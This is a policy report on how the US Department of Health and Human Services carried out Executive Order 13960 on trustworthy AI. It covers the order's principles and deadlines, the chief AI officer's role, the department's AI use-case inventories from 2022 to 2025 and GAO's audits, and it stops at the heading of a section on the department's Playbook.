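# How the US Department of Health and Human Services carried out Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI

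## What did Executive Order 13960 require of HHS?

*Executive Order 13960* (2020), titled "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government", set nine principles for how civilian agencies of the United States government use artificial intelligence (AI). It also required each agency to list its AI uses, check them against the order, and fix or retire those that did not comply. President Donald Trump signed the order on December 3, 2020, and the Federal Register (2020) published it five days later.

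The order covers the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose divisions largely manage themselves. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and conducts medical research, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks disease, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the large public health insurance programs. These divisions run most of the department's AI systems, so HHS headquarters depends on them for much of what the order requires of "each agency".

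HHS both uses and regulates AI, but the order governs only its use. The order would apply to a model that FDA staff used to sort incoming safety reports, but not to the FDA's decision on whether a company may sell a diagnostic device that contains AI. Regulation is covered by an executive order of February 2019 and a November 2020 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues binding policy to agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that six of the agencies it reviewed had regulatory authority over AI, and that only HHS and the Justice Department had written the plan the memorandum called for. Because that plan concerns regulation, it is not evidence of how HHS handled its own AI systems.

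### The nine principles

Under section 3 of the order, agencies "shall adhere to" nine principles whenever they design, develop, acquire or use AI. The policy statement in section 2 is softer, providing that agencies shall "be guided by" them.

1. Lawful and respectful of the nation's values. Agencies must keep their AI within the Constitution and all other law and policy, including the rules on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
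2. Purposeful and performance-driven. Agencies must "seek opportunities" to use AI where the benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and where they can assess and manage those risks.
3. Accurate, reliable and effective. Agencies must match each application to the uses for which its developers trained the AI, and must ensure that it performs accurately, reliably and effectively there.
4. Safe, secure and resilient. Applications must withstand systematic vulnerabilities, deliberate manipulation by adversaries and other malicious exploitation.
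5. Understandable. Subject matter experts, users and others must be able to understand how an application works and what it produces, though only "sufficiently" and "as appropriate".
6. Responsible and traceable. Agencies must define and assign human roles, and must use each system for its intended purpose. They "should" also document its design, inputs and outputs, "as appropriate and to the extent practicable".
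7. Regularly monitored. Agencies must regularly test applications against the principles. They "should" keep some means of replacing or switching off any application that departs from its intended use or from the order.
8. Transparent. Agencies must disclose relevant information about their AI to "appropriate stakeholders", including Congress and the public, "to the extent practicable" and within the laws that protect privacy and sensitive information.
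9. Accountable. Agencies must put safeguards in place, then monitor, audit and document compliance with them. They must also give "appropriate training" to the staff responsible for AI.

The order most heavily qualifies its requirements for understandability, documentation and disclosure, which an outsider would need in order to check a system. An HHS division could withhold a good deal and still argue that it had complied. The requirements for accuracy and safety have no such qualifiers, but the order does not specify how to measure either, how accurate a system must be, how often an agency must test it, or who should do the testing. Section 2 left such matters to "common policy guidance" from OMB.

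The principle on purpose and performance is also weaker than it first looks. Its wording requires agencies to look for worthwhile uses of AI and only implies a ban on uses whose risks outweigh their benefits.

### The inventory and its deadlines

Unlike the order's principles, Section 5 sets deadlines, and it is the part of the order that an auditor can most easily measure an agency against. It requires each agency to prepare a yearly inventory of its non-classified and non-sensitive AI use cases, including planned ones. A use case is one application of AI to one agency task.

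Each deadline after the first runs from the completion of an earlier step. The Chief Information Officers Council (CIO Council), the body of federal technology chiefs, first had 60 days to set the format. The Federal Data Strategy's *Community and Shared Actions* (2021), a government-wide plan for that year, treated the order as requiring action by the council and agencies in 2021. The council issued its guidance in October 2021, about eight months late. GAO gives only the month, so the last column below shows the latest possible due date for each later step.

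| Step | Time allowed | Date on the order's own calendar | Latest date after the October 2021 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIO Council publishes criteria and format | 60 days from the order | February 1, 2021 | (October 2021) |
| Agency completes its inventory | 180 days from the guidance | July 31, 2021 | April 29, 2022 |
| Agency shares the inventory with other agencies | 60 days from the inventory | September 29, 2021 | June 28, 2022 |
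| Agency approves a consistency plan and publishes the inventory | 120 days from the inventory | November 28, 2021 | August 27, 2022 |
| Agency tries to carry out the plan | 180 days from approval | May 27, 2022 | February 23, 2023 |

These dates assume that an agency takes all the time allowed at each step. They fit GAO's calculation that consistency plans were due in August 2022. They also mean that HHS missed no deadline by having no inventory in the summer of 2021, because the time allowed for preparing one had not started. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, reported in *Agencies Begin to Comply with 2020 Executive Order on AI Transparency* that some agencies complied with parts of the order during the summer of 2022.

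According to GAO, the 2021 guidance required agencies to give only basic information about each use case: a name, an owner, a contact, a summary, a life-cycle stage and a yes or no on public release. The template offered four life-cycle stages: planned, or in production for less than six months, less than a year, or more than a year. None of these items required an agency to report whether the use case met the nine principles. The 2023 guidance added that question.

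Section 5 also requires an agency, while compiling its inventory, to review the AI it already operates for "any inconsistencies with this order". The agency must then write a plan, called a consistency plan here, to bring each inconsistent application into line or retire it. The requirement covers every existing application within the order's scope, including those that were running before December 2020. The duty to carry out the plan is weaker, because agencies "shall strive" to implement an approved plan, "subject to existing resource levels". An agency must publish its inventory, but section 5 does not require it to publish its plan or send it to OMB. The plan needs approval only from within the agency.

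The responsible official gives that approval. Section 8 gave each agency 30 days, until January 2, 2021, to name one or more officials to coordinate implementation of the principles with its data governance body and to work with other agencies. The order set no rank for the post and did not create the position of chief AI officer, although Oki Mek soon held that title at HHS. GAO found that by September 2023 the department's responsible official was its chief information officer. Chief AI officers have since replaced responsible officials across government, first under President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and now under OMB policy.

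### What the order leaves out

The order uses the broad definition of AI in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which includes machine learning and other techniques that approximate a cognitive task. The order covers new and existing systems, AI embedded in larger systems, and AI that contractors build for an agency. It excludes AI in defense and national security systems, AI inside common commercial products such as word processors and map navigation, and AI research and development.

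The research exclusion matters most for HHS because so much of the department's work is research. GAO describes a chatbot that helps the HHS security team by sending automated email replies to general questions about physical security. The order clearly covers this chatbot because it does ordinary agency business. The order would not cover a model that an NIH laboratory built purely to study how a disease progresses.

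Real projects are harder to classify, partly because research projects can later go into use. GAO found that nine agencies, including HHS, had wrongly listed a total of 277 research uses in their first inventories. State Department officials explained that they had listed theirs because they expected the projects to go into use. The order's principles "should inform" research aimed at future government applications, but the order has no test for when a project stops being research.

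Under OMB's later *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies must list a research use if its purpose is to develop a particular application for agency use, if the AI already controls or significantly influences a decision about individuals, or if there is an approved agreement to move it into operations. The NIH model would therefore have to be listed in the inventory once it began to significantly influence decisions about patients, even if its builders still regarded it as an experiment.

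The same guidance has narrowed the exclusion for commercial products. Agencies must now certify whether they use any of 20 common kinds of AI, reporting each kind once instead of listing every instance. The 20 include AI tools in word processors and AI-driven map applications for planning travel, the order's two examples of what agencies could leave out.

### What could enforce it

No patient, company or advocacy group can take HHS to court for breaking the order, because Section 10 creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government or its employees. Section 10 also makes implementation subject to available appropriations, and the order contains no penalty for an agency that misses a deadline. Oversight is left to the White House and to GAO audits. GAO can only make recommendations, and one of the 19 agencies that received them in 2023 rejected its recommendation outright.

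The White House was also late. Executive Order 13960 gave OMB 180 days, until June 1, 2021, to post a roadmap of the policy guidance it planned to write, with timelines and, where appropriate, a schedule for public engagement. GAO marked this requirement as met only because of Executive Order 14110, which was issued almost 29 months after the deadline. That reading is generous, since the task belonged to the director of OMB and GAO accepted a later president's order instead. OMB missed another deadline, set for September 2021 under the AI in Government Act of 2020, for a memorandum on how agencies should acquire and use AI. By November 2023 it had released only a draft.

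For nearly three years, agencies had nine principles and no OMB guidance on how to apply them. GAO concluded that the lack of guidance had contributed to agencies' failure to put basic AI management practices in place. This explains some of the delay, but it is a weaker excuse for not having a consistency plan. The plan's deadline depended on the inventory, and the inventory depended on the CIO Council's format, but neither depended on the roadmap. By September 2023, ten agencies had written a plan and eight, including HHS, had not.

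### Whether the order still applies

The order is still in force, although other instruments now cover much of what it required. Under Biden, OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* replaced the inventory guidance first issued under section 5, but not the 2020 order itself. The new guidance relied on Executive Order 14110 and a statute. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 at the start of his second term, but as Brookings points out in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under it.

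Executive Order 13960 remained in effect through these changes. In memorandum M-25-21, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) kept the annual inventory and listed the 2020 order among the laws and policies with which the memorandum's requirements are consistent. In July 2025 Trump signed a further order, on the AI models that agencies buy, which includes the phrase "Building on Executive Order 13960" (Federal Register, 2025). OMB also cited the 2020 order as one of three sources of the reporting requirement for the inventories that agencies had to publish by January 28, 2026.

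Another of those three sources is a statute, the *Advancing American AI Act* (2022), in the U.S. Code, which became law on December 23, 2022. On the order's nine principles, section 7224 only requires the director of OMB to "consider" them when writing guidance for agencies, alongside the recommendations of a national security commission and the views of many officials and outside experts. Congress did not bind HHS to the principles.

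Section 7225 directs OMB to require every agency head to prepare and maintain an inventory of AI use cases, share it with other agencies and make it public to the extent practicable. This duty began within 60 days of enactment and runs for five years, so it ends by February 2028. Until then, HHS would have to maintain an inventory even if a future president revoked Executive Order 13960.

Section 7225 has no counterpart to the consistency plan, so the order remains the only source of the duty to review existing AI against the principles and to fix or retire what falls short. OMB's reporting fields for 2025 no longer include whether a use case is consistent with the order. Agencies must instead report whether it is "high-impact", the category in M-25-21 for AI that must meet minimum risk practices.

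## How did the order shape the first agenda of the chief AI officer?

HHS had its first chief AI officer, Oki Mek, within weeks of the order. The order gave him a short list of compliance tasks. Most of the rest of his agenda was to get HHS to use more AI, which the department had been planning since 2019.

### Mek's appointment

GovExec's biography *Oki Mek* dates his assignment as chief AI officer to December 14, 2020, eleven days after Trump signed the order. Mek had been a senior adviser to the department's chief information officer. Perryn Ashmore, who then held that post, told the press about the appointment a month later, according to Nextgov's *HHS Names First Ever Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2021). GovCIO Media's *HHS Establishes ‘AI Ambition’ in New Strategy* also dates the appointment to January. Mek may have started work before anyone announced his appointment, but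 no source explains the gap.

Each agency had to name a responsible official by January 2, 2021. The date of Mek's appointment would matter if he was that official, because only the December date meets the deadline. None of the HHS documents or press reports about his appointment identifies the official. Ashmore put Mek in charge of coordinating work on the order's principles, which is close to how section 8 describes the role. But he named Mek chief AI officer "for the Office of the Chief Information Officer", and the responsible official had to act for the whole department. GAO found that the chief information officer held the role in 2023. Ashmore may have held it from the start and left the work to Mek, but that is a guess.

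It is also unclear when HHS created Mek's office, the Office of the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer (OCAIO). *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024), a study of how federal departments responded to a White House framework on AI rights, dates it to December 2020, citing Mek's LinkedIn profile and the Nextgov article. Both are evidence about his job, not the office. HHS was using the office's name by September 2021, when it appeared in the department's *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook* (2021). No source gives a founding date for the office that is independent of when Mek started.

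### The tasks that came from the order

Ashmore told Nextgov that Mek would lead "a broad set of deliverables" and named three of them. Each corresponds to a section of the Trump administration's order:

- **A yearly inventory of AI use cases** (section 5(b)).
- **Participation in interagency bodies on AI** (section 6). The CIO Council had until January 17, 2021 to recommend which bodies agencies should join, so Ashmore assigned this task before the list was due.
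- **A review of existing AI systems for consistency with the order** (section 5(c)).

Ashmore did not mention the consistency plan that had to follow the review. He was only giving examples, so the omission proves little by itself, but it is notable because HHS had not written the plan by September 2023.

### The January 2021 strategy

Ashmore also expected Mek to follow an AI strategy roadmap by Charles Keckler, an associate deputy secretary. The department set out its thinking publicly in HHS's seven-page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021). Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS releases AI strategy, establishes AI council* reports that Mek released it on LinkedIn on January 24, which was four days after Trump left office.

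The strategy aimed to make staff comfortable with AI, to spread what worked in pilot projects to other parts of HHS, and to do both faster. HHS divided the work into four focus areas.

- **Workforce and culture.** HHS would train staff, publicize AI projects and encourage employees to suggest uses.
- **Innovation and research.** HHS would form partnerships with universities, companies and other levels of government, and use shared priorities to guide research grants.
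- **Tools and resources.** Divisions would share data, tools and expertise so that they did not build the same thing twice.
- **Ethical, trustworthy AI.** HHS would "translate" the order's directives for the divisions and give them department-specific principles.

HHS cited the order three times in the strategy, once in a general statement of alignment, once as a basis for overseeing public-private partnerships, and once in the focus area on trustworthy AI. It also said it would inventory active and planned use cases, but did not mention that the order required this.

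The strategy omits the order's requirement to review every AI system already in use, although Ashmore had assigned that review to Mek less than two weeks earlier. HHS instead left the divisions to continue "evaluating AI use cases and mitigating risk" in their own fields.

There are two versions of the strategy, both dated January 2021. Only one includes a promise to promote the evaluation of AI for "accuracy, effectiveness, and health equity", which is the closest HHS came to the testing that the order required. The other version also lacks the word "ethical" in the heading of the fourth focus area and "non-biased" in the text under it. Press reports from January 2021 match the fuller version, while Mek's slides from a year later use the shorter heading. HHS has not explained the difference.

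### The AI Council and the community of practice

Two new bodies were to carry out the strategy. The AI Council would set priorities, track progress against timelines and performance indicators, and report each year to the secretary. Mek said in Nextgov's *HHS Makes Strategic Moves to Achieve Ultimate ‘Artificial Intelligence Ambition’* (2021) that the council's chair would be a senior official who reported directly to the secretary, with Mek as co-chair and division leaders in the other seats. The second body, a community of practice, would bring together data scientists, developers, health scientists and program leaders to share lessons and tools.

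The council was slow to start. Around the end of 2021, GovCIO Media's *HHS Releases Trustworthy AI Playbook, Website* still listed "standing up" the council among the department's tasks for 2022. Mek's slides from January 14, 2022, available from the HHS office that coordinates health information technology (ONC, 2022), described the council's governance model as a draft. Other slides in the set described the council as if it were already meeting, so it may have begun work informally.

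Under the draft, the council would help divisions comply with the trustworthy AI principles. Its members would vote on formal recommendations, department-wide priorities, joint work products and the council's own procedures, but these votes could not force a division to change or retire a system.

### How much of this the order caused

HHS would probably have written most of the strategy without the order. Mek told Nextgov that HHS began planning it in 2019 and that leadership meetings and workshops ran throughout 2020. The work included assessing the department's readiness for AI, and participants kept asking for a single department-wide strategy. The order was not signed until December 2020, so it cannot have prompted this work. The February 2019 order on American leadership in AI, which HHS also cited, is a more likely influence.

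Lage and colleagues describe the strategy as partly a response to both orders. This description fits the focus area on trustworthy AI, but the goals of adoption, scaling and workforce training were already in place.

The order's role in Mek's own appointment is less clear. His biography connects the two, and the timing is consistent with that. However, Ashmore attributed the appointment to AI's role in "overall technology modernization", and the order required only a responsible official, not a new position. HHS also needed someone to run the strategy anyway. The order probably affected when HHS made the appointment more than whether it did.

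The order most clearly added compliance work to the agenda. In January 2021 Mek said that his office would support "executive order implementation compliance", including a standard framework for trustworthy AI. That framework became the Playbook. The inventory was partly new. HHS planned to build it from existing data, including answers to a data call under the President's Management Agenda, but the order required HHS to prepare it every year and publish it.

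Of the officer's first tasks, the review of existing systems came most directly from the order. Mek's account of the planning in 2019 and 2020 includes no similar task. The review was also the only task that could have led HHS to use less AI, and HHS gave it to an official whose main job was to increase adoption.

### The separate memorandum on regulation

Mek's office also dealt with M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), the November 2020 OMB memorandum on regulating AI outside government. The memorandum carried out the February 2019 order on American leadership in AI, though it is easy to confuse with Executive Order 13960.

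HHS wrote the regulatory plan that the memorandum called for. It also used the Playbook to address both the order and the memorandum, matching its own six principles to the order's nine and the memorandum's ten. HHS made fairness one of its six principles. The memorandum, M-21-06, also has a separate principle on fairness and nondiscrimination, while the order deals with civil rights under its principle on lawfulness.

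### What authority the office had

Mek had little power over the divisions. In October 2021, he said that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had a far larger budget and more "hard authority" to carry out its strategy, Federal News Network reported. In *HHS AI chief sees promise in emulating the DOD*, Nyczepir (2021) described Mek's challenge as getting more money, staff and power to convene people. Mek relied on persuasion instead. He called AI "a team sport" and wanted every division to have a voice in the strategy, according to GovCIO Media's *HHS AI Chief Calls for Collaboration in Strategy Execution*.

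The chief AI officer's office turned the order's requirements into recommendations for HHS divisions. The order required agencies to review their existing AI and prepare an inventory. In the Playbook, HHS only "encouraged" divisions to assess their existing systems and submit a list of use cases, and it stated that the Playbook was not a formal policy or standard.

Persuasion was a reasonable way to spread good practice among divisions that largely manage themselves, but a poor way to carry out the review, because a division had little reason to volunteer that one of its systems broke the rules. Headquarters could not easily find such systems itself. Mek said in the same month that it was hard to tell where the department's data was or who held it.

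The office's position in HHS was a disadvantage, because it was under the chief information officer, who reported to the assistant secretary for administration. Chief information officers also changed often. Karl Mathias, appointed in early 2022, was the eighth in seven years, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A council chair with direct access to the secretary might have made up for this, but Mek was still presenting the council's governance model as a draft six weeks before he left.

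### Who inherited the order's duties

Mek left HHS on February 26, 2022, before the order's deadlines for the first inventory (late April) and the consistency plan (late August). Greg Singleton took over in March 2022 and became responsible for both.

Singleton's time in the post ended in 2024, when OMB began to require chief AI officers at the executive level. HHS made Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology, its acting chief AI officer (Alder, *HHS names acting chief AI officer as it searches for permanent official*). A department spokesperson said OMB aimed to improve accountability for AI, which suggests that the post Mek and Singleton held had ranked too low.

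That July, HHS moved OCAIO from the administration office to Tripathi's health technology policy office and put it under a new chief technology officer. On its inventory page, HHS (2024) made OCAIO responsible for the yearly list and cited Executive Order 13960 as the source of the requirement. But in its reorganization notice, *Statement of Organization, Functions, and Delegations of Authority* (2024), HHS assigned no one the review of existing systems. The closest match is a broader duty to set internal governance and risk management for the department's own AI, which DLA Piper's *HHS stands up new office for artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, and health technology* (2024) listed among the chief AI officer's responsibilities.

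Meghan Dierks started as permanent chief AI officer on December 30, 2024, according to FedScoop's *HHS names three officials to lead AI technology and data portfolios*. Four months later, Politico reported that Peter Bowman-Davis had the job, but HHS would not comment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS taps AI chief*. By September 30, 2025, Clark Minor was acting chief, the title he used in HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). If Politico was right, six people had held the post in less than five years, two of them as acting chief.

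On March 31, 2026, HHS (2026) reversed the 2024 move and put the chief AI officer back under the chief information officer, by then Minor. Three days later, HHS's *Statement of Organization, Functions, and Delegations of Authority* (2026) moved the chief information officer out of the administration office to report directly to the secretary and deputy secretary. The chief AI officer is therefore closer to the top of the department than Mek was. OCAIO's listed functions are still to develop policy and guidance and to work with the divisions, and they don't include the power to shut down a system.

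Neither 2026 document names the current chief AI officer. Minor is the last person HHS publicly identified in the role. By mid-2026 the office also had a deputy chief, Arman Sharma, whom HIPAA Journal quoted.

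## What did the HHS inventories disclose?

HHS listed 50 uses of AI in its first public inventory, for fiscal year 2022, and 447 in its fourth, for fiscal year 2025. The department's use of AI did grow, but the two counts are a poor measure of how much, because the first list left out many uses that HHS had reported to OMB and the reporting rules changed before each new inventory.

### The first inventory

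Little is known about how OCAIO compiled the first inventory. HHS has not publicly explained which existing data the office used, what the divisions sent in or how anyone checked the entries.

HHS did not date the file, so its publication date is also unknown. It was public by August 15, 2023, when FedScoop's *HHS’s artificial intelligence use cases more than triple from previous year* compared it with the next inventory. That does not show whether HHS published it by late August 2022, the latest date the order allowed.

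HHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* is a three-page table that gives a name, an office and a short summary for each use. HHS labeled the first two columns 1A and 1C, which suggests that it cut columns from a longer form. The CIO Council also required a life-cycle stage and a contact for each use, but HHS published neither.

NIH reported 23 of the 50 entries, and most of its tools sort or search text such as grant applications and journal articles. CMS reported ten, including a model that ranks health care providers within its fraud prevention system. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reported seven, six of which were small aids to searching or tagging content, such as spelling corrections and auto-filled queries. But one NIH institute reported a set of AI tools as a single entry, so the total depended partly on how finely each division split up its work.

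In one entry, for a pool of security data, CMS wrote that "There is no actual ML/AI work being done here today", but it expected opportunities for such work in one to two years. The order covers planned uses, so the entry may belong in the inventory. However, the inventory had no column for life-cycle stage, so readers knew the entry's status only because CMS mentioned it.

### Why the counts differ

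HHS reported 87 AI use cases to OMB for fiscal year 2022, the fourth most among the agencies GAO reviewed. It marked 52 as releasable. For the other 35, HHS either answered that they should not be made public or did not answer, and GAO did not separate the two groups.

The published table has 50 entries, two fewer than HHS had marked as releasable. The missing two may be in a set of slides, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, in which HHS described eight examples in more detail. Two FDA projects appear only in the slides: a handheld device for detecting counterfeit drugs and a system for forecasting chemical hazards in food. Adding them to the table gives 52, but HHS has not confirmed this explanation. The total is also 52 only if a slide about CMS fraud models describes the same work as the table's fraud entries, and the descriptions do not match closely.

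### What a reader could check

The HHS slides included performance figures that the table left out. Two of the examples show that even the slides gave limited information.

NIH has to send each grant application to a program officer with the right scientific background. Staff used to do this by hand, which caused bottlenecks. NIH trained a system, the Internal Referral Module, to analyze each application's title, abstract, aims and public health relevance and refer it to a suitable officer. HHS reported that the module was 92% accurate, that it had eliminated the bottlenecks, and that grants experts could make the final decision.

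The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) built a chatbot for its grants portal, which has more than 45,000 users and generates about 25,000 support calls a year. The chatbot answers common, simple questions and can open a support ticket. HHS reported that the chatbot resolved 90% of inquiries without support staff.

| Principle in the order | NIH referral module | HRSA chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
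| Lawful | No information on privacy or legal review | No information on privacy or legal review |
| Purposeful | Clear benefit, no discussion of risks | Clear benefit, no discussion of risks |
| Accurate | 92%, with no description of the test | 90% resolved, with no measure of correct answers |
| Safe and secure | No information | No information |
| Understandable | Inputs named, method only outlined | Software platform named, method only outlined |
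| Responsible and traceable | Experts can make the final decision | Support tickets, but no defined human role |
| Regularly monitored | No information | No information, although the chatbot changes with use |
| Transparent | Public description | Public description |
| Accountable | No information on audits or staff training | No information on audits or staff training |

The accuracy figures are less informative than they look. HHS did not explain what counted as a correct referral. If NIH compared the module with past staff decisions, the 92% measures how often the module agreed with staff, even when staff were wrong. HRSA's 90% measures how often staff were not needed, rather than how often the chatbot was right. Depending on HRSA's definition, a question might count as resolved if the grantee gave up and closed the window.

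NIH gave better evidence for another tool, which predicts whether a clinical trial or guideline will later cite a research paper. In the table, NIH reported an accuracy of 84% and an F1 score of 0.56. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses true cases or raises false alarms. It is a useful check on accuracy because a model can have high accuracy and a much lower F1 score when most papers fall into one group.

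HHS mentioned the experts' role only in the slide on the referral module. In the table, HHS wrote that the module "automatically refers" applications, so someone who read only that entry would reasonably conclude that no person was involved. HHS did not report in either document how often staff overrule the module.

### GAO's audit of the inventory

GAO audited 23 civilian agencies between April 2022 and December 2023. It compared each agency's inventory with the CIO Council's instructions, ran electronic tests for obvious errors, and reviewed written responses from officials who knew the data. This method can detect a blank field or a duplicate entry but is unlikely to detect an AI system that a division never reported.

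GAO found three problems with the HHS inventory:

- HHS left out some of the required information.
- It gave life-cycle stages that were not among the template's four choices.
- It included research projects that it should have excluded.

GAO did not publish the number of errors at each agency. Across all agencies, 346 of 1,241 use cases had no life-cycle stage recorded, and another 151 had one that was not in the template. The template caused some of these problems. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, who had entered "FDA approved" as a stage, told GAO that the choices did not fit their projects and did not include "other".

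HHS was fairly typical, since 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories had problems with them. GAO found no duplicates in the HHS inventory and no uses that the department later decided were not AI. It rated HHS as having "fully implemented" the duties to prepare and publish an inventory, but that rating covered only whether an inventory existed, not whether it was complete or accurate.

GAO recommended that HHS add the missing information and make sure its data followed the instructions, and HHS agreed. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in April 2026, but its last status note dates from July 2024, when it had received no update from HHS. The department has since published two more detailed inventories, so the recommendation may remain open partly because of a lack of follow-up. A newer inventory would not necessarily have been enough to close it, however. When the Department of Homeland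 Security sent GAO its 2023 inventory in response to a similar recommendation, GAO found that gaps remained.

### How HHS compared with other agencies

HHS did better than many agencies just by publishing an inventory. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford searched public records in October and November 2022 for evidence that agencies had carried out three federal AI laws, including the 2020 order. They checked up to 220 agencies for inventories and found that nearly half had published none, even when those agencies demonstrably used machine learning.

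GAO's results look much better. All 20 agencies that reported using AI had prepared an inventory by September 2023, and GAO counted 18 agencies as having made theirs public. The two findings are compatible because the Stanford team covered many more agencies, looked almost a year earlier and could count only public inventories.

Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise, leadership and staff, made worse by vague instructions. They also recommended that the government specify how to interpret an agency's failure to respond. Missing entries from a division within HHS are also hard to interpret. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which prepares for health emergencies, has no entries in the 2022 table, but FedScoop counted 25 in the 2023 inventory. A reader in 2022 could not have known whether the division had no AI, had not replied, or had kept its uses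 off the public list.

### From 50 use cases to 447

| Division | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 23 | 47 | 82 | 124 |
| CDC | 3 | not available | 55 | 103 |
| CMS | 10 | not available | 41 | 73 |
| FDA | 3 | 44 | 27 | 67 |
| All of HHS | 50 | 163 | 271 | 447 |

The NIH figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). The figures for the other three divisions are calculated from a Bipartisan Policy Center analysis, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. The article gives the number of uses at each stage as percentages, but the NIH "percentages" add up to 124, the number of NIH uses, so the numbers are almost certainly counts. For each of the other three divisions, the 2025 figure is the sum of its counts, and the 2024 figure is calculated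 from that sum and the published growth rate.

HHS's 2023 inventory listed 163 use cases, more than three times the 50 it had previously published and 87% more than the 87 it had reported to OMB. Karl Mathias, then the department's chief information officer, told FedScoop that the tripling was "indicative of HHS's commitment to leverage trustworthy AI", but some of the new entries may be among the 35 that HHS had previously kept off the list. The FDA's increase from 3 to 44 also seems too large to consist only of a single year's new projects.

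The 2023 inventory was more useful than the first because HHS added the stage of every use, whether a contractor was involved and, for some uses, the dates of the main steps. It still contained mistakes. For example, HHS listed a CDC tool for removing personal information from text as in development or acquisition, but gave it an implementation date of May 2, 2023.

**2024.** The department's health technology policy office (ASTP), which then housed OCAIO, reported in *Three Quick Points about the 2024 HHS AI Use Case Inventory* that the number of use cases had risen 66% from 2023, to 271. That total included 16 use cases that HHS had retired, a category absent from FedScoop's breakdown of the 2023 inventory. Without them, the increase was 56%.

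The stages of the listed uses are better evidence of real growth. HHS had 104 uses in operation and maintenance in 2024, up from about 59 a year earlier. Chatbot entries also rose from seven to more than two dozen, according to Government Executive (2025). Yet the FDA's count fell from 44 to 27 in 2024, and no source explains why. The FDA may have dropped research projects or merged entries, and either would make its 148% increase in 2025 partly a recovery. From 2023 to 2025, the FDA's count rose 52%.

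The 2025 total of 447 comes from OMB's government-wide inventory, as reported in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). It fits the 65% increase that other outlets found in the file HHS posted in late January 2026. Government Executive called these use cases "active", which is misleading because more than half were in pre-deployment or pilot phases, according to FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'*. In the four divisions in the table, HHS had deployed 141 of 367 uses and retired 31.

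HHS reported more AI use cases than any other agency, but it accounted for only 176 of the roughly 1,850 that agencies added that year, according to Government Executive's figures, or less than 10%. The outlet nevertheless wrote that HHS drove the growth in federal AI.

As of June 2026, HHS listed the inventories for fiscal years 2022 to 2025 on its website and none for 2026.

### How the reporting rules affected the count

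According to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, some year-to-year changes in federal inventories come purely from better reporting, partly because agencies had been confused about whether to include research. The Bipartisan Policy Center gave a similar warning about HHS's 2025 increases.

Several of OMB's rules for 2025 tended to raise the number of uses reported. Agencies had to include a use when they were unsure whether it belonged, unless it fell under a specific exclusion. They had to list a retired use for one more year. They could not withhold a use merely because the public never interacted with it, or to avoid embarrassment.

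OMB's separate list for common commercial uses had the opposite effect. HHS gave ChatGPT to all its employees in September 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare. Using it to draft a memo falls under the separate list, so a tool available to the whole workforce may add little or nothing to the 447, even though a project that nobody has used yet adds one.

Readers cannot tell from the public files how much of the growth was new AI. HHS published its 2025 inventory without the unique code it had included for each entry in 2024, as OMB allowed, so readers cannot reliably match a use across years if its name has changed. HHS also listed 35 uses in the "implementation and assessment" stage in 2024, and none of the four stages used in 2025 matches that one exactly.

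### What the newer inventories added

OMB's form for 2025 covers much more than the original three columns. An agency may have to describe the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs and vendor, the data used to train or test it, and any demographic variables in the model. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow, told FedScoop that the HHS inventory was among the more detailed for 2025.

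The extra detail revealed some sensitive uses. The department's Office for Civil Rights disclosed that it was piloting ChatGPT to find patterns in court rulings affecting Medicaid services, citing "staffing shortages." The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) planned to use AI to verify the identities of adults who apply to sponsor unaccompanied children. It had also deployed two tools from Palantir to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programs.

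HHS labeled few uses as high-impact, which raised questions among researchers and advocates. In 2024, it also put few uses in the Biden administration's similar category, for AI that affects people's rights or safety. That category included four of the department's 271 uses, or about 1.5%, according to FedScoop's *HHS reports 66% increase in AI uses as agencies release inventories*. The share across government was roughly 16%. A low share is plausible because HHS runs many search tools and help desks, but the inventory has too little information for an outsider to check the department's judgment.

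The clearest gap was in privacy information. HHS included OMB's field for a link to each use's privacy impact assessment, which explains how a system handles personal information. But HHS indicated where to find the assessment for only one entry in the 2025 inventory. For the rest, it gave no link or said the assessment was forthcoming or not public. HHS also left many other fields blank or marked them as sensitive.

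Performance figures remained hard to check. The CDC's entry for a pilot of OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches sources and writes reports, cited an internal study in which 94% of prompts produced "successful, high-quality reports". To check that figure, or the 92% given for the NIH referral module three years earlier, a reader would need to know who judged the results and by what standard.

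## Did HHS apply the principles to its AI systems?

In its Playbook of September 2021, HHS gave its divisions detailed advice on applying the order's principles but did not require them to follow that advice. Two years later, GAO found that the department still had no plan for fixing or retiring systems that did not meet the principles. OMB issued binding rules in 2024, which cover only AI with serious effects on people.

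### The Playbook

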